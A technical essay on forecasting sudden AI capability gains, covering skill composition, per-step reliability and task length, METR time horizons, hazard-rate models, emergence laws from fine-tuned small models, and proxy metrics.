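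Researchers also disagree about what should come before reinforcement learning. Cheng, Yin and colleagues got the best results by fine-tuning on single skills first, and found that a model fine-tuned on mixed questions gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning. Kong and colleagues got better results from fine-tuning on chains. They also report that reinforcement learning helps most with new combinations when its training combinations don't overlap with those used in fine-tuning, and least when it repeats them. In the biography experiment, both stages drew on the same pool of mixed questions, which may be why reinforcement learning added so little. If so, the effect of training on compositions depends on whether they are new to the model, as well as on how many there are.

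The most striking result comes from general instruction following. Wei, Du and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 4,000 single-skill instructions and then tried adding 500 that each combined two skills. Its score on WildBench, where another model grades answers to complex requests, rose from −22.75 to 23.91, and combinations of more skills generally raised it somewhat further. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better ability to combine skills, because the new examples may also have taught the model to write fuller answers, which graders tend to like. Adding 500 more single-skill instructions of the same quality would have been a useful control.

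For a forecaster, $\kappa$ depends heavily on a decision that the component scores don't reflect: whether the developer will train the model on compositions of the relevant kind. Suppose the five skills are at 90%, $\kappa$ is 0.05, and there is a 40% chance that the developer will add training that raises it to 0.8. The expected success rate is

$$0.4 \times 0.47 + 0.6 \times 0.03 \approx 0.21$$

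but the model will actually be at about 47% or about 3%. If the event is a success rate above 30%, the forecast should be 40%, and better measurements of the five skills would barely change it. Finding out what the developer plans to train on would change it a great deal.

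## Forecasting success on long tasks from the reliability of single steps

Developers increasingly use frontier models as agents, which carry out a task through a long series of actions such as running commands and editing files. A week of software engineering involves too many skills to list and test. Researchers who apply the product rule to agents therefore usually treat a task as a chain of similar steps, all of which must succeed. They then need only one success rate, that of a single step.

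### From step reliability to task length

Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs a mistake. It then completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the number of steps that the agent completes half the time:

$$n \ln p = \ln 0.5, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

With $p = 0.99$, this is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or about 69 steps. With $p = 0.999$, it is about 693.

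| Success per step | Steps completed at 50% success | Success on a 20-step task | Success on a 200-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 98% | 34 | 67% | 2% |
| 99% | 69 | 82% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 98% | 82% |

When accuracy on single steps rises from 98% to 99.9%, success on the 200-step task rises from 2% to 82%. Someone watching only the single-step test might conclude that progress had almost stopped, because its score rose by less than two points.

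When errors are rare, $n$, the number of steps in a task the agent completes half the time, is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles $n$. On any long task, success rises from 10% to 90% as the error rate falls by a factor of about 22, or roughly four and a half halvings. How sudden the jump appears over time therefore depends on how quickly developers can halve the error rate.

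### Does step accuracy stay constant?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived the same formula and tested its main assumption. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the total after those two words is −18. The model had the plan and all the facts it needed, so the experiment measured only whether it could keep repeating an easy step.

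The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a perfect run after 15 turns. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, its chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although their accuracy on the first step differed little.

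Sinha and colleagues tested why accuracy fell during a run by replacing the model's earlier answers with an artificial history that contained a chosen share of mistakes. Even with no mistakes in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, apparently because the models handled long inputs less well. Adding mistakes lowered it further. They call this effect self-conditioning, in which a model that sees its own errors becomes more likely to make new ones. Models with more than 200 billion parameters had almost no trouble with the long input, but mistakes in the history still lowered their accuracy. The mistakes did not affect Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

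If a single mistake ruins the task, a forecaster should use the accuracy of each step when all the earlier ones were right. Self-conditioning lowers the average accuracy late in a run, but only in runs that have already failed, so using that average in the formula makes the forecast too pessimistic. Using the accuracy of the first step makes it too optimistic. If the agent can repair mistakes, self-conditioning does reduce its chance of success.

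Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words the models could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If the chain formula holds here, Gemini's accuracy per step was about 99.81% and GPT-5's about 99.99%. At those rates, both would usually get full marks on a 100-question test of single steps.

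The experiment tested 2025 models, and a long sum is an unusual long task because a model could add the numbers in any order. Real tasks also let an agent choose between several routes and go back to correct mistakes. The experiment is good evidence that near-perfect accuracy on single steps doesn't guarantee success on a long task, but forecasters can't use it to determine the error rate of an agent doing software engineering.

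### METR's time horizon

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so METR measures their length by how long a skilled person needs. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent on each task, normally six times, and fits a curve:

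$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks that take a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and a program can check the results.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also excludes tasks that anyone could split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

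When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure for METR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest 50% horizon, at 59 minutes, and the best models' horizons were doubling about every seven months. Growth has since been faster. A LessWrong post, *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, lists a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 on an enlarged set of tasks, and a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the latest update, from November 2026, gives models such as GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about a human work week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

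Extending the trend would have forecast progress well over that year. METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025. Going from 5 hours 20 minutes to 40 hours takes 2.9 doublings, so extending the 131-day trend would have given a date around the start of January 2027 for a 40-hour horizon, slightly later than it came.

The newest values are also the least certain. METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

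### The half-life model

The chain formula carries over to time horizons if we treat each minute of human working time as a step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each such minute. Its success rate then halves with every additional stretch of length $h$, like the remaining amount of a radioactive substance:

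$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model also turns the 50% horizon into a horizon for any other success rate $s$:

$$\frac{T_s}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln s}{\ln 0.5}$$

For 80%, the ratio is 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon one sixty-ninth. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as they have recently, the delay would be less than two years. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% success on tasks of a given length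 would take about 16 months, or four and a half doublings.

METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's for two later models:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model | METR's 80% horizon | 50% horizon ÷ METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
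| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 5.5 |

Ord considered the first gap small enough to be noise, but the other two are harder to dismiss as noise. Part of the difference may come from METR's fitting method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, and doesn't rule out 50% longer. Even the larger correction would raise GPT-5's 80% horizon only to about 38 minutes.

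### Do agents fail less often as a task goes on?

Ord abandoned the constant failure rate in February 2026, after another researcher fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

The hazard is the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far. If $k = 1$, the hazard is constant, as in the half-life model. If $k$ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. $k$ was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. As models improved, $k$ hardly changed and $\lambda$ grew. Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones.

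The choice of curve makes a large difference away from the 50% horizon. Here are three curves for GPT-5. All have a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, and the last two also match METR's 80% horizon:

| Curve | 99% horizon | Success on tasks of about nine hours |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 2 minutes | 6% |
| METR's curve | about 30 seconds | 24% |
| Weibull | about 14 seconds | 17% |

The two flatter curves can disagree far more when they are fitted to all the data instead of two points. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve, and that we can't tell from the data which curve is right. A forecast of when agents will be 99% reliable therefore depends mostly on a guess about the curve's shape.

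A flatter curve also means that the success rate rises more slowly. If the curve is as steep as METR's for GPT-5, the success rate on tasks of a given length takes nearly eight doublings of the horizon to rise from 10% to 90%, which is about 28 months at the recent rate instead of 16.

But a flat curve doesn't show that an agent gets more reliable as it works through a task. In a footnote to the 2025 paper, Ord had noted that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. Its average success rate on one-hour tasks is 72%. With a single constant hazard, that rate would imply 7% success on eight-hour tasks, but the average is 29% because the agent still completes most of the easier ones. The hazard therefore seems to fall with task length, although it is constant within every task.

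Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if $\beta$ in METR's curve is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly the same curve, and so can tasks in which the hazard *rises*. $\beta$ is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, and METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5 meet this condition. But Zhao's own fits give both models a $\beta$ slightly above 1, so the measured ratio depends on how someone processes the data.

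Running the same task repeatedly can distinguish between the explanations. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its attempts at two-hour tasks. If it has a 50% chance on every task, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of similar length therefore differ a great deal in difficulty.

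Zhao's method builds on this comparison. Let $Z$ be the difficulty of a particular task, so that one run succeeds with probability $e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$, where $s$ sets the time scale. If runs are independent, the chance that two both succeed is the square of this:

$$\left(e^{-Z(t/s)^k}\right)^2 = e^{-2Z(t/s)^k} = e^{-Z\left(2^{1/k}\,t/s\right)^k}$$

Succeeding on two runs of a task of length $t$ is thus as likely as succeeding on one run of a task of length $2^{1/k}t$. If the hazard is constant, two successes on one-hour tasks are as likely as one success on a two-hour task. The equivalent single task is longer than two hours if the hazard falls and shorter if it rises.

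Zhao found no clear sign of a falling hazard for any model in METR's public data. In the older of two data releases, the results pointed to a rising hazard for the five strongest models. In the newer release, the same comparison pointed to a rising hazard for three of the five strong models with enough data. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten strong models in the newer release clearly showed a rising hazard.

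Even a clear result could be explained in two ways. An agent might make more mistakes as it gets further into a task, as the models without reasoning did in the running-sum experiment. Or longer tasks might be harder for agents than their human times suggest. METR's data can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because each task has only one length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives some support to the second by showing that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and then rises steadily, so going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

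For now, forecasters have no good reason to assume that agents become steadier as a task goes on. They can use METR's curve near the 50% horizon to estimate the average success rate on tasks of a certain length without settling whether agents do become steadier. That average may be a poor guide to one particular task, so forecasters who care about a single task should test shorter versions of it, each several times.

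### Recovery, hard steps and shared causes of failure

Error recovery can produce a jump that tests of single steps don't predict. Suppose the agent makes a mistake on a fraction $\epsilon$ of steps but finds and repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes before they do any damage. Only $\epsilon(1-r)$ of the steps then end in failure, and the number of steps at 50% success becomes

$$n \approx \frac{0.69}{\epsilon(1-r)}$$

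An agent that gets 99% of steps right and can't recover from mistakes has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. If it learns to repair 90% of its mistakes, it has the same chance on a task of about 690 steps, although its accuracy on single steps hasn't changed. A forecaster can estimate $r$, the share of mistakes the agent repairs, by inserting mistakes into runs and counting how often the agent corrects them.

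Steps that differ in reliability cause a different problem. If 99 steps each succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 30% of the time, average step accuracy is 99.2%, and the chain formula gives a 45% chance of completing all 100, but the true chance is 27%. Raising the hard step to 99.9% would bring the chance of completing the whole task to 90%, while improving only the other 99 steps could not raise it above 30%.

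Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces must swap places by sliding and jumping. They gave the models the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time, repeating each question until one answer was three votes ahead. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time. Voting doesn't help on those moves because the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

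Forecasts based on length alone can mislead. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle 20% of the time with 13 pieces on each side, which takes 195 moves, and 96% of the time with 16, which takes 288. The longer puzzle presumably contained fewer of the positions where the model went wrong. Different models also tended to fail on different moves, so a list of one model's hard steps may not apply to another. An agent attacking a computer network could similarly stall at a single hard step.

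Letting the model look ahead helped with the hard moves. When the votes disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had it work out eight moves at a time, so that a wrong move could lead to a visible contradiction while the model could still change it. GPT-5.2 then solved both sizes every time, and o4-mini's success rate with 12 pieces on each side rose from 16% to 56%. The models were the same, so a forecast for an agent has to specify both the model and the software around the model.

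When failures share a cause, multiplying the success rates of the steps usually underestimates the success rate on the whole task. Suppose an agent misunderstands the instructions on one task in five and then gets each step right 95% of the time, but makes no mistakes on the other four. Its average step accuracy is 99%, which would give it a 37% chance of completing 100 steps if failures were independent. But it completes about 80% of 100-step tasks.

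Shared causes of failure also make retrying less useful. If failures are independent, an agent with a 37% chance of success per attempt has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. If the agent misunderstands the same tasks every time, five attempts raise its success rate only from about 80% to 81%. Someone forecasting what an attacker could do with many attempts needs to know how often repeated runs fail on the same tasks, which the time horizon alone doesn't measure. If a developer fixes the cause of the misunderstanding, all of the affected tasks may become solvable at once.

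## Forecasting from fine-tuned small models

Forecasters can extrapolate a step success rate or a time horizon only if current agents sometimes succeed. When every existing model scores at chance on a task, Snell and colleagues fine-tune weak models on it until some succeed, then infer where the ability would appear in a model that has seen only a few examples in its prompt. The method needs examples of the task to train on, but not a list of component skills.

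### From checkpoints at chance to a forecast

Snell and colleagues worked mainly with OpenLLaMA, an open series of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the weaker checkpoints score at about chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and scores rise only in stronger checkpoints. Fine-tuned checkpoints show the same pattern, but their scores start to rise at a higher pretraining loss, and so in a weaker model. Fine-tuning on more examples shifts this point to an even higher loss. At equal loss, the shift was the same for all three model sizes.

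For a fixed amount of fine-tuning data, they describe performance with

$$\text{performance} = A\,\max(E-L,\,0)+B$$

where $L$ is the model's pretraining loss, $B$ is the score before the ability appears, $E$ is the loss at the bend and $A$ is how fast the score climbs afterwards. The emergence law describes how the bend moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, $D$:

$$E(D)=k\,(\ln D)^{\alpha}+C$$

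They fit all the constants at once to the scores of all the fine-tuned checkpoints, giving more weight to smaller fine-tuning sets. Then they set $D$ to the number of worked examples in the prompt, such as five for MMLU, and take the resulting $E$ as the forecast.

Here is an example with invented values. Four checkpoints take a test with four answer options:

| Examples | Loss 2.15 | Loss 2.05 | Loss 1.95 | Loss 1.85 |
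|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, in the prompt | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 100, fine-tuning | 25% | 25% | 25% | 31% |
| 1,000, fine-tuning | 25% | 25% | 34% | 44% |
| 10,000, fine-tuning | 32% | 42% | 52% | 62% |

If scores climb by 10 points for every 0.1 of loss, the fine-tuned rows bend at about 1.91, 2.04 and 2.22. The law reproduces these with $k = 0.005$, $\alpha = 2$ and $C = 1.80$. For five examples,

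$$E(5) = 0.005 \times (\ln 5)^2 + 1.80 \approx 1.81$$

so the ability should appear with prompting alone soon after the strongest checkpoint, once the loss has fallen from 1.85 to 1.81.

But a straight line in $\ln D$, with $\alpha = 1$, also passes within 0.02 of all three bends, and it gives a forecast of 1.69. The two curves fit the data almost equally well, but the second forecast requires four times as much further improvement in loss.

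Snell and colleagues therefore estimate a range as well as a single value. They draw 100,000 random sets of constants, with better-fitting sets more likely to be drawn, and calculate $E$ for each. The middle 90% of the results form the interval. This sampling was unstable until they adjusted the temperature, a setting that controls how heavily a poor fit counts against a set of constants. They tried seven temperatures and kept the highest one that left the peak of the distribution at the best estimate, so the width of the interval partly reflects that choice. Refitting the law to 1,000 random resamples of the data gave roughly similar intervals on most tasks.

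### How accurate were the forecasts?

They tested the law on four tasks: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, in which the model judges whether English sentences are grammatical. They fitted it to 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and used the larger models to find the true bend. The last column gives the longest lead at which a forecast succeeded.

| Task | Predicted loss at the bend | 90% interval | Actual | Longest lead in compute |
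|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.825–1.869 | 1.814 | 4.3× |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.813–2.003 | 1.984 | 3.9× |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.712–1.804 | 1.833 | 2.3× |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.827 | 1.9× |

All four predictions met the paper's standard for success, an error of at most 0.1 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). But the true bend came after the 90% interval for MMLU and before the one for CoLA, although such intervals should miss only about one time in ten. On GSM8K, the best estimate itself fell just outside its interval. Four tasks are too few to measure calibration, but these problems are a reason to use wider intervals.

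An error of 0.1 nats can also correspond to a large difference in compute. Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 13 and 34 billion parameters were trained on the same amount of text, and their losses differ by 0.1 nats. If that is a fair guide, a forecast could count as a success and still be wrong by a factor of about 2.6 in compute, which is more than the entire lead on CoLA or CommonsenseQA. The errors in the table are smaller, from 0.003 to 0.064 nats.

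To measure the lead, Snell and colleagues removed the latest checkpoints and fitted the law again. The forecast errors rose abruptly. On MMLU, the error was 0.076 nats without the last two of six checkpoints and 0.664 without the last three. The second error is more than twice the gap between LLaMA 2's 7- and 70-billion-parameter models. On CommonsenseQA, removing only the latest checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985. The lead for GSM8K is also slightly overstated, because one forecast between two successful ones narrowly failed.

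The choice of fine-tuning examples also mattered. Snell and colleagues drew two random samples of each size. On CommonsenseQA, fitting the law to only the first set gave an error of 1.557 nats, while fitting it to only the second gave 0.035. A forecaster who can't check the forecast should at least repeat the procedure with different samples and distrust the forecast if the results disagree.

### Data quality and harder problems

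Developers could use the law to compare sets of pretraining data without training a large model on each. Snell and colleagues tested this on two versions of OpenLLaMA trained on different text. Because the two versions' pretraining losses weren't comparable, the researchers measured both models' loss on the same held-out web text. The law predicted that MMLU performance would begin to rise at a loss of 2.311 for the second version and 2.254 for the first. The actual values were 2.318 and 2.226, so the law's ranking of the second version above the first was correct. This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of picking the better dataset.

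The other case study is closer to what a forecaster of dangerous abilities would want. APPS is a set of difficult programming problems. With prompting alone, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 models solved 0.04% of them, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. Fine-tuning also moved the bend on APPS, and the law predicted that the prompted bend would occur at a loss of about 1.36, compared with the largest model's loss of 1.5. Using a scaling law for the LLaMA 2 series, Snell and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach that bend, with a 90% interval of 244 to 509 billion. Resampling the data widened the interval to between 225 and 830 billion.

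Checking this forecast requires a larger model trained on the same data. The forecast reaches 4.6 times beyond the largest LLaMA 2 model, slightly further than any forecast the earlier tests confirmed. It relies on three models, the minimum for locating a bend, and on a scaling law fitted to four losses that the researchers read off a published graph.

### What can go wrong

The method requires a training set for the ability being forecast. The smallest useful sets often had a few hundred examples, and they were important because they are closest in size to the handful of examples in a prompt. Without the two smallest sizes, the error on CoLA rose from 0.064 to 0.634 nats. A few hundred examples are easy to find for school maths but would be much harder to collect for a week-long engineering project or an attack on a hardened network, and producing them might itself be dangerous.

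Fine-tuning can also raise a score without teaching the ability. For example, a model scores 2.6% on GSM8K by always giving the most common answer in the training data. Snell and colleagues can add a constant to their formula to account for this kind of gain, but a constant won't help if stronger checkpoints also learn the answer format more easily. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) recommends scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, since models usually learn a format quickly and the ability more slowly.

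The law predicts how a base model will respond to a prompt, but few people now use base models. Developers add reinforcement learning, and a model's score after fine-tuning is a poor guide to its performance after this further training. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), which used more than a million GPU hours on mathematical reasoning, found many cases in which high fine-tuning scores were misleading. Loss on held-out reasoning examples and pass@k for large k (the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts) were better predictors, raising $R^2$ and rank correlation by up to 0.5.

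*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) similarly found that base models with higher pass@k generally had higher pass@k after reinforcement learning. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to pretraining checkpoints, it improved both pass@1 and pass@32. When they fine-tuned first, reinforcement learning mainly made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. Fine-tuning also lowered scores on six general tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. A checkpoint fine-tuned for a forecast might therefore lose a component skill that a broader composite task needs.

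Random variation between training runs adds further error. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that the point of emergence varies with the random seed. If every checkpoint in a fit comes from the same run, the fitted law may predict the wrong point of emergence for the next run.

The biggest limitation is the forecast's short range. Even in the best case, someone must already have trained a model with almost a quarter of the compute at which the ability appears. A developer could use the forecast a quarter of the way through a long run to decide whether to continue, but it would be little help in planning several model generations ahead. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's forecasts for abilities that had already begun to improve, which reached about 1,000 times further in compute.

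### Does fine-tuning supply the skills or the ability to combine them?

Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the bend. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that pretraining would eventually make, or it might bring out an ability the model already has. In terms of skill composition, the fine-tuning examples might supply a missing component skill, or they might teach the model to combine skills it already has.

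Some evidence suggests that models already have much of the ability before fine-tuning. On MMLU, Snell and colleagues restricted fine-tuning to a rank-1 update, the simplest possible change to each weight matrix they adjusted, and this moved the bend about as far as full fine-tuning did. Adding examples to the prompt had almost no effect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning mainly strengthens mechanisms that a model already has. But *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can also teach a model behaviour that it would not have produced on its own.

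Donoway and colleagues propose a way to measure how much a model learns from its fine-tuning examples. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}$ the finished model's average loss on new ones. The excess description length is

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 examples, and each model's loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5. The first model's loss stays at 2.0 for ten examples and then drops straight to 0.5, so its EDL is $10 \times 1.5 = 15$ nats. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000 examples, so its EDL is about 750 nats. The second model had far more to learn. The first probably had the ability already, and the ten examples only identified the task.

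Donoway and colleagues expect a recognisable curve for tasks that require many separate pieces of knowledge. The information gained per example should rise as the model gets close to having seen every piece, then fall. If there are 20 pieces and each example shows one at random, the model needs about 72 examples on average to see them all. They analyse simplified mathematical cases and leave the experiments to a companion study.

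EDL helps to separate learning something new from bringing out an existing ability, but it doesn't show whether the new thing is a component or the ability to combine components. An experiment by Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, separates the two. It uses strings of five digits and two operations: F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, wrapping round after 9. Composite problems require two to four operations and include both kinds. Qu trained some copies of a small model on F alone and others on both operations, gave some of each up to 300 composite examples, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to all of them. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

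| Training before reinforcement learning | F alone | G alone | Composites before | Composites after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F, then 300 composites | 97% | 0% | 0.3% | 17% |
| F and G | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G, then 100 composites | 100% | 100% | 6% | 45% |
| F and G, then 300 composites | 100% | 100% | 75% | 99% |

The same 300 examples raised composite accuracy to 75% when the model had already learned G, but only to 0.3% when it hadn't. The other two models showed the same pattern, with 96% versus 0.1% for Gemma-3-1B and 19% versus 0.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. A large gain from a few hundred composite examples therefore suggests that the model already had the component skills but lacked the ability to combine them.

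Two of Qu's results complicate this. The model that had seen G only inside composites scored 0% when tested on G alone, although it used G correctly in some full solutions, so a component test can miss a skill that the model has. Gemma, trained on both operations but no composites, never solved a test problem in 64 attempts, yet averaged 48% after reinforcement learning. It had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems beforehand, which was apparently enough for learning to start.

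Qu also suggests giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. If success rises steeply with a little help, the model can probably carry out the remaining steps but can't organise the whole solution.

To extend the emergence law, a forecaster could fine-tune two copies of the model at each checkpoint, one on the component skills alone and the other on an equal number of composite examples, and compare how far each moves the bend. If training on the components alone moves it, the base model lacked a component skill. If only the composite examples move it, and the model passed tests of the component skills before fine-tuning, the base model lacked the ability to combine those skills. If neither moves it much, as in Okawa and colleagues' failed attempts to fine-tune their image model, the training set may be too small or fine-tuning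 may be overwriting other skills.

The answer affects which value of $D$ to use. If the base model lacks only combination ability, and the developer will train on similar compositions anyway, a forecast based on five examples in a prompt will predict the ability too late. In the invented example above, the prompted ability appears at a loss of 1.81. A developer who trains on 1,000 relevant examples would see it at 2.04, which two of the four existing checkpoints have already passed. For both the developer and an outsider who can fine-tune an open model, the relevant forecast is $E(D)$ at the amount of data they are likely to use.

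### Small proxy models and proxy metrics

No other group appears to have published a replication of the emergence law. Later researchers have mostly looked for a more informative score instead of fine-tuning the small models. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) note that a small model's accuracy can be misleading about how larger models will perform. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model tended to fall with more training, while larger models improved.

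Their method, rBridge, takes a solution written by a frontier model and measures how well the small model predicts each token of it. The loss on token $i$ is

$$w_i \times (-\ln p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the small model gives the token and $w_i$ is based on the frontier model's own confidence in it. The aim is to give a crucial step in the reasoning more weight than a line break or a choice of phrase. A small model that could never write the solution may still predict parts of it better as training continues.

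Koh and colleagues used checkpoints of models with 1, 13 and 32 billion parameters, all trained on the same data, and fitted curves relating the smallest model's rBridge score to the larger models' accuracy. Across six tests of mathematics, science, common sense and coding, the average error was 1.4 percentage points for the 13-billion-parameter model and 1.5 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

Citing Snell and colleagues, they also fine-tuned the small model and used its accuracy as the predictor. On the four tests where they report this, the average error was 5.1 points, compared with 4.4 for accuracy without fine-tuning and 1.4 for rBridge. This counts against using a fine-tuned small model's score as a direct stand-in for a larger model's score. It doesn't test the emergence law, because they didn't vary the amount of fine-tuning data or extrapolate a bend in the performance curve.

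Koh and colleagues also got these small errors on an easier problem than forecasting a jump. They fitted the curve to the large model's accuracy at most of the training stages, then predicted the stages they had left out. Someone whose models all score at chance has no such curve to fit. In a stricter test, they fitted a curve on one pretraining dataset and used it to predict how a 7-billion-parameter model would perform after training on another. The errors on four benchmarks were between 0.04 and 1.4 points, but on CommonsenseQA the prediction was 54% and the result was 45%. This test still required a large model already trained on the first dataset.

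*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* extends the idea to 80 scores. Each score combines one of ten measurements with one of eight ways of weighting the tokens. One measurement, for example, is whether the expert's next token is among the model's top five predictions. The expert solutions can come from people or from a closed model, because the method needs only their text.

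Its longest forecast used checkpoints of one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B. The researchers fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The proxy's average error over ten multiple-choice tests was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. The proxy was the most accurate of the three on only five of the ten tests, but it avoided the largest errors.

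That reach is over four times the best result for the emergence law, but the two numbers measure different things. The ten tests are fairly easy, not hard reasoning tasks on which the early checkpoints all failed. On harder tests in mathematics, science and programming, the researchers extrapolated only the proxy score, not accuracy. They did so over about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of the score's range. A proxy score can improve smoothly while accuracy stays flat, so a forecaster would still have to know the proxy score at which accuracy jumps. A forecaster could try replacing $L$ in the emergence law with a proxy score and using fine-tuning to locate the bend.

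Proxy scores also don't transfer reliably between different kinds of model. When the same researchers ranked 18 reasoning models from six families, rBridge's average rank correlation with actual performance was 0.33, about the same as for ordinary loss (0.36). Koh and colleagues had designed rBridge for a different use, with small and large models trained on the same data. A weighted combination of the 80 scores reached 0.81 on tests left out of the fitting, though no single score was best everywhere.

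Small proxy models also need careful tuning. *Small-Scale Experiments* varied training settings such as the learning rate and found that only 7.9% of random choices brought a 4-million-parameter model within 0.1 bits per character of its best loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model. The researchers couldn't fit a reliable scaling law with 16 settings at each size and needed 256 to get an accurate one. A forecaster who tries only a few settings may mistake the effects of poor tuning in small models for evidence about how larger ones will behave.

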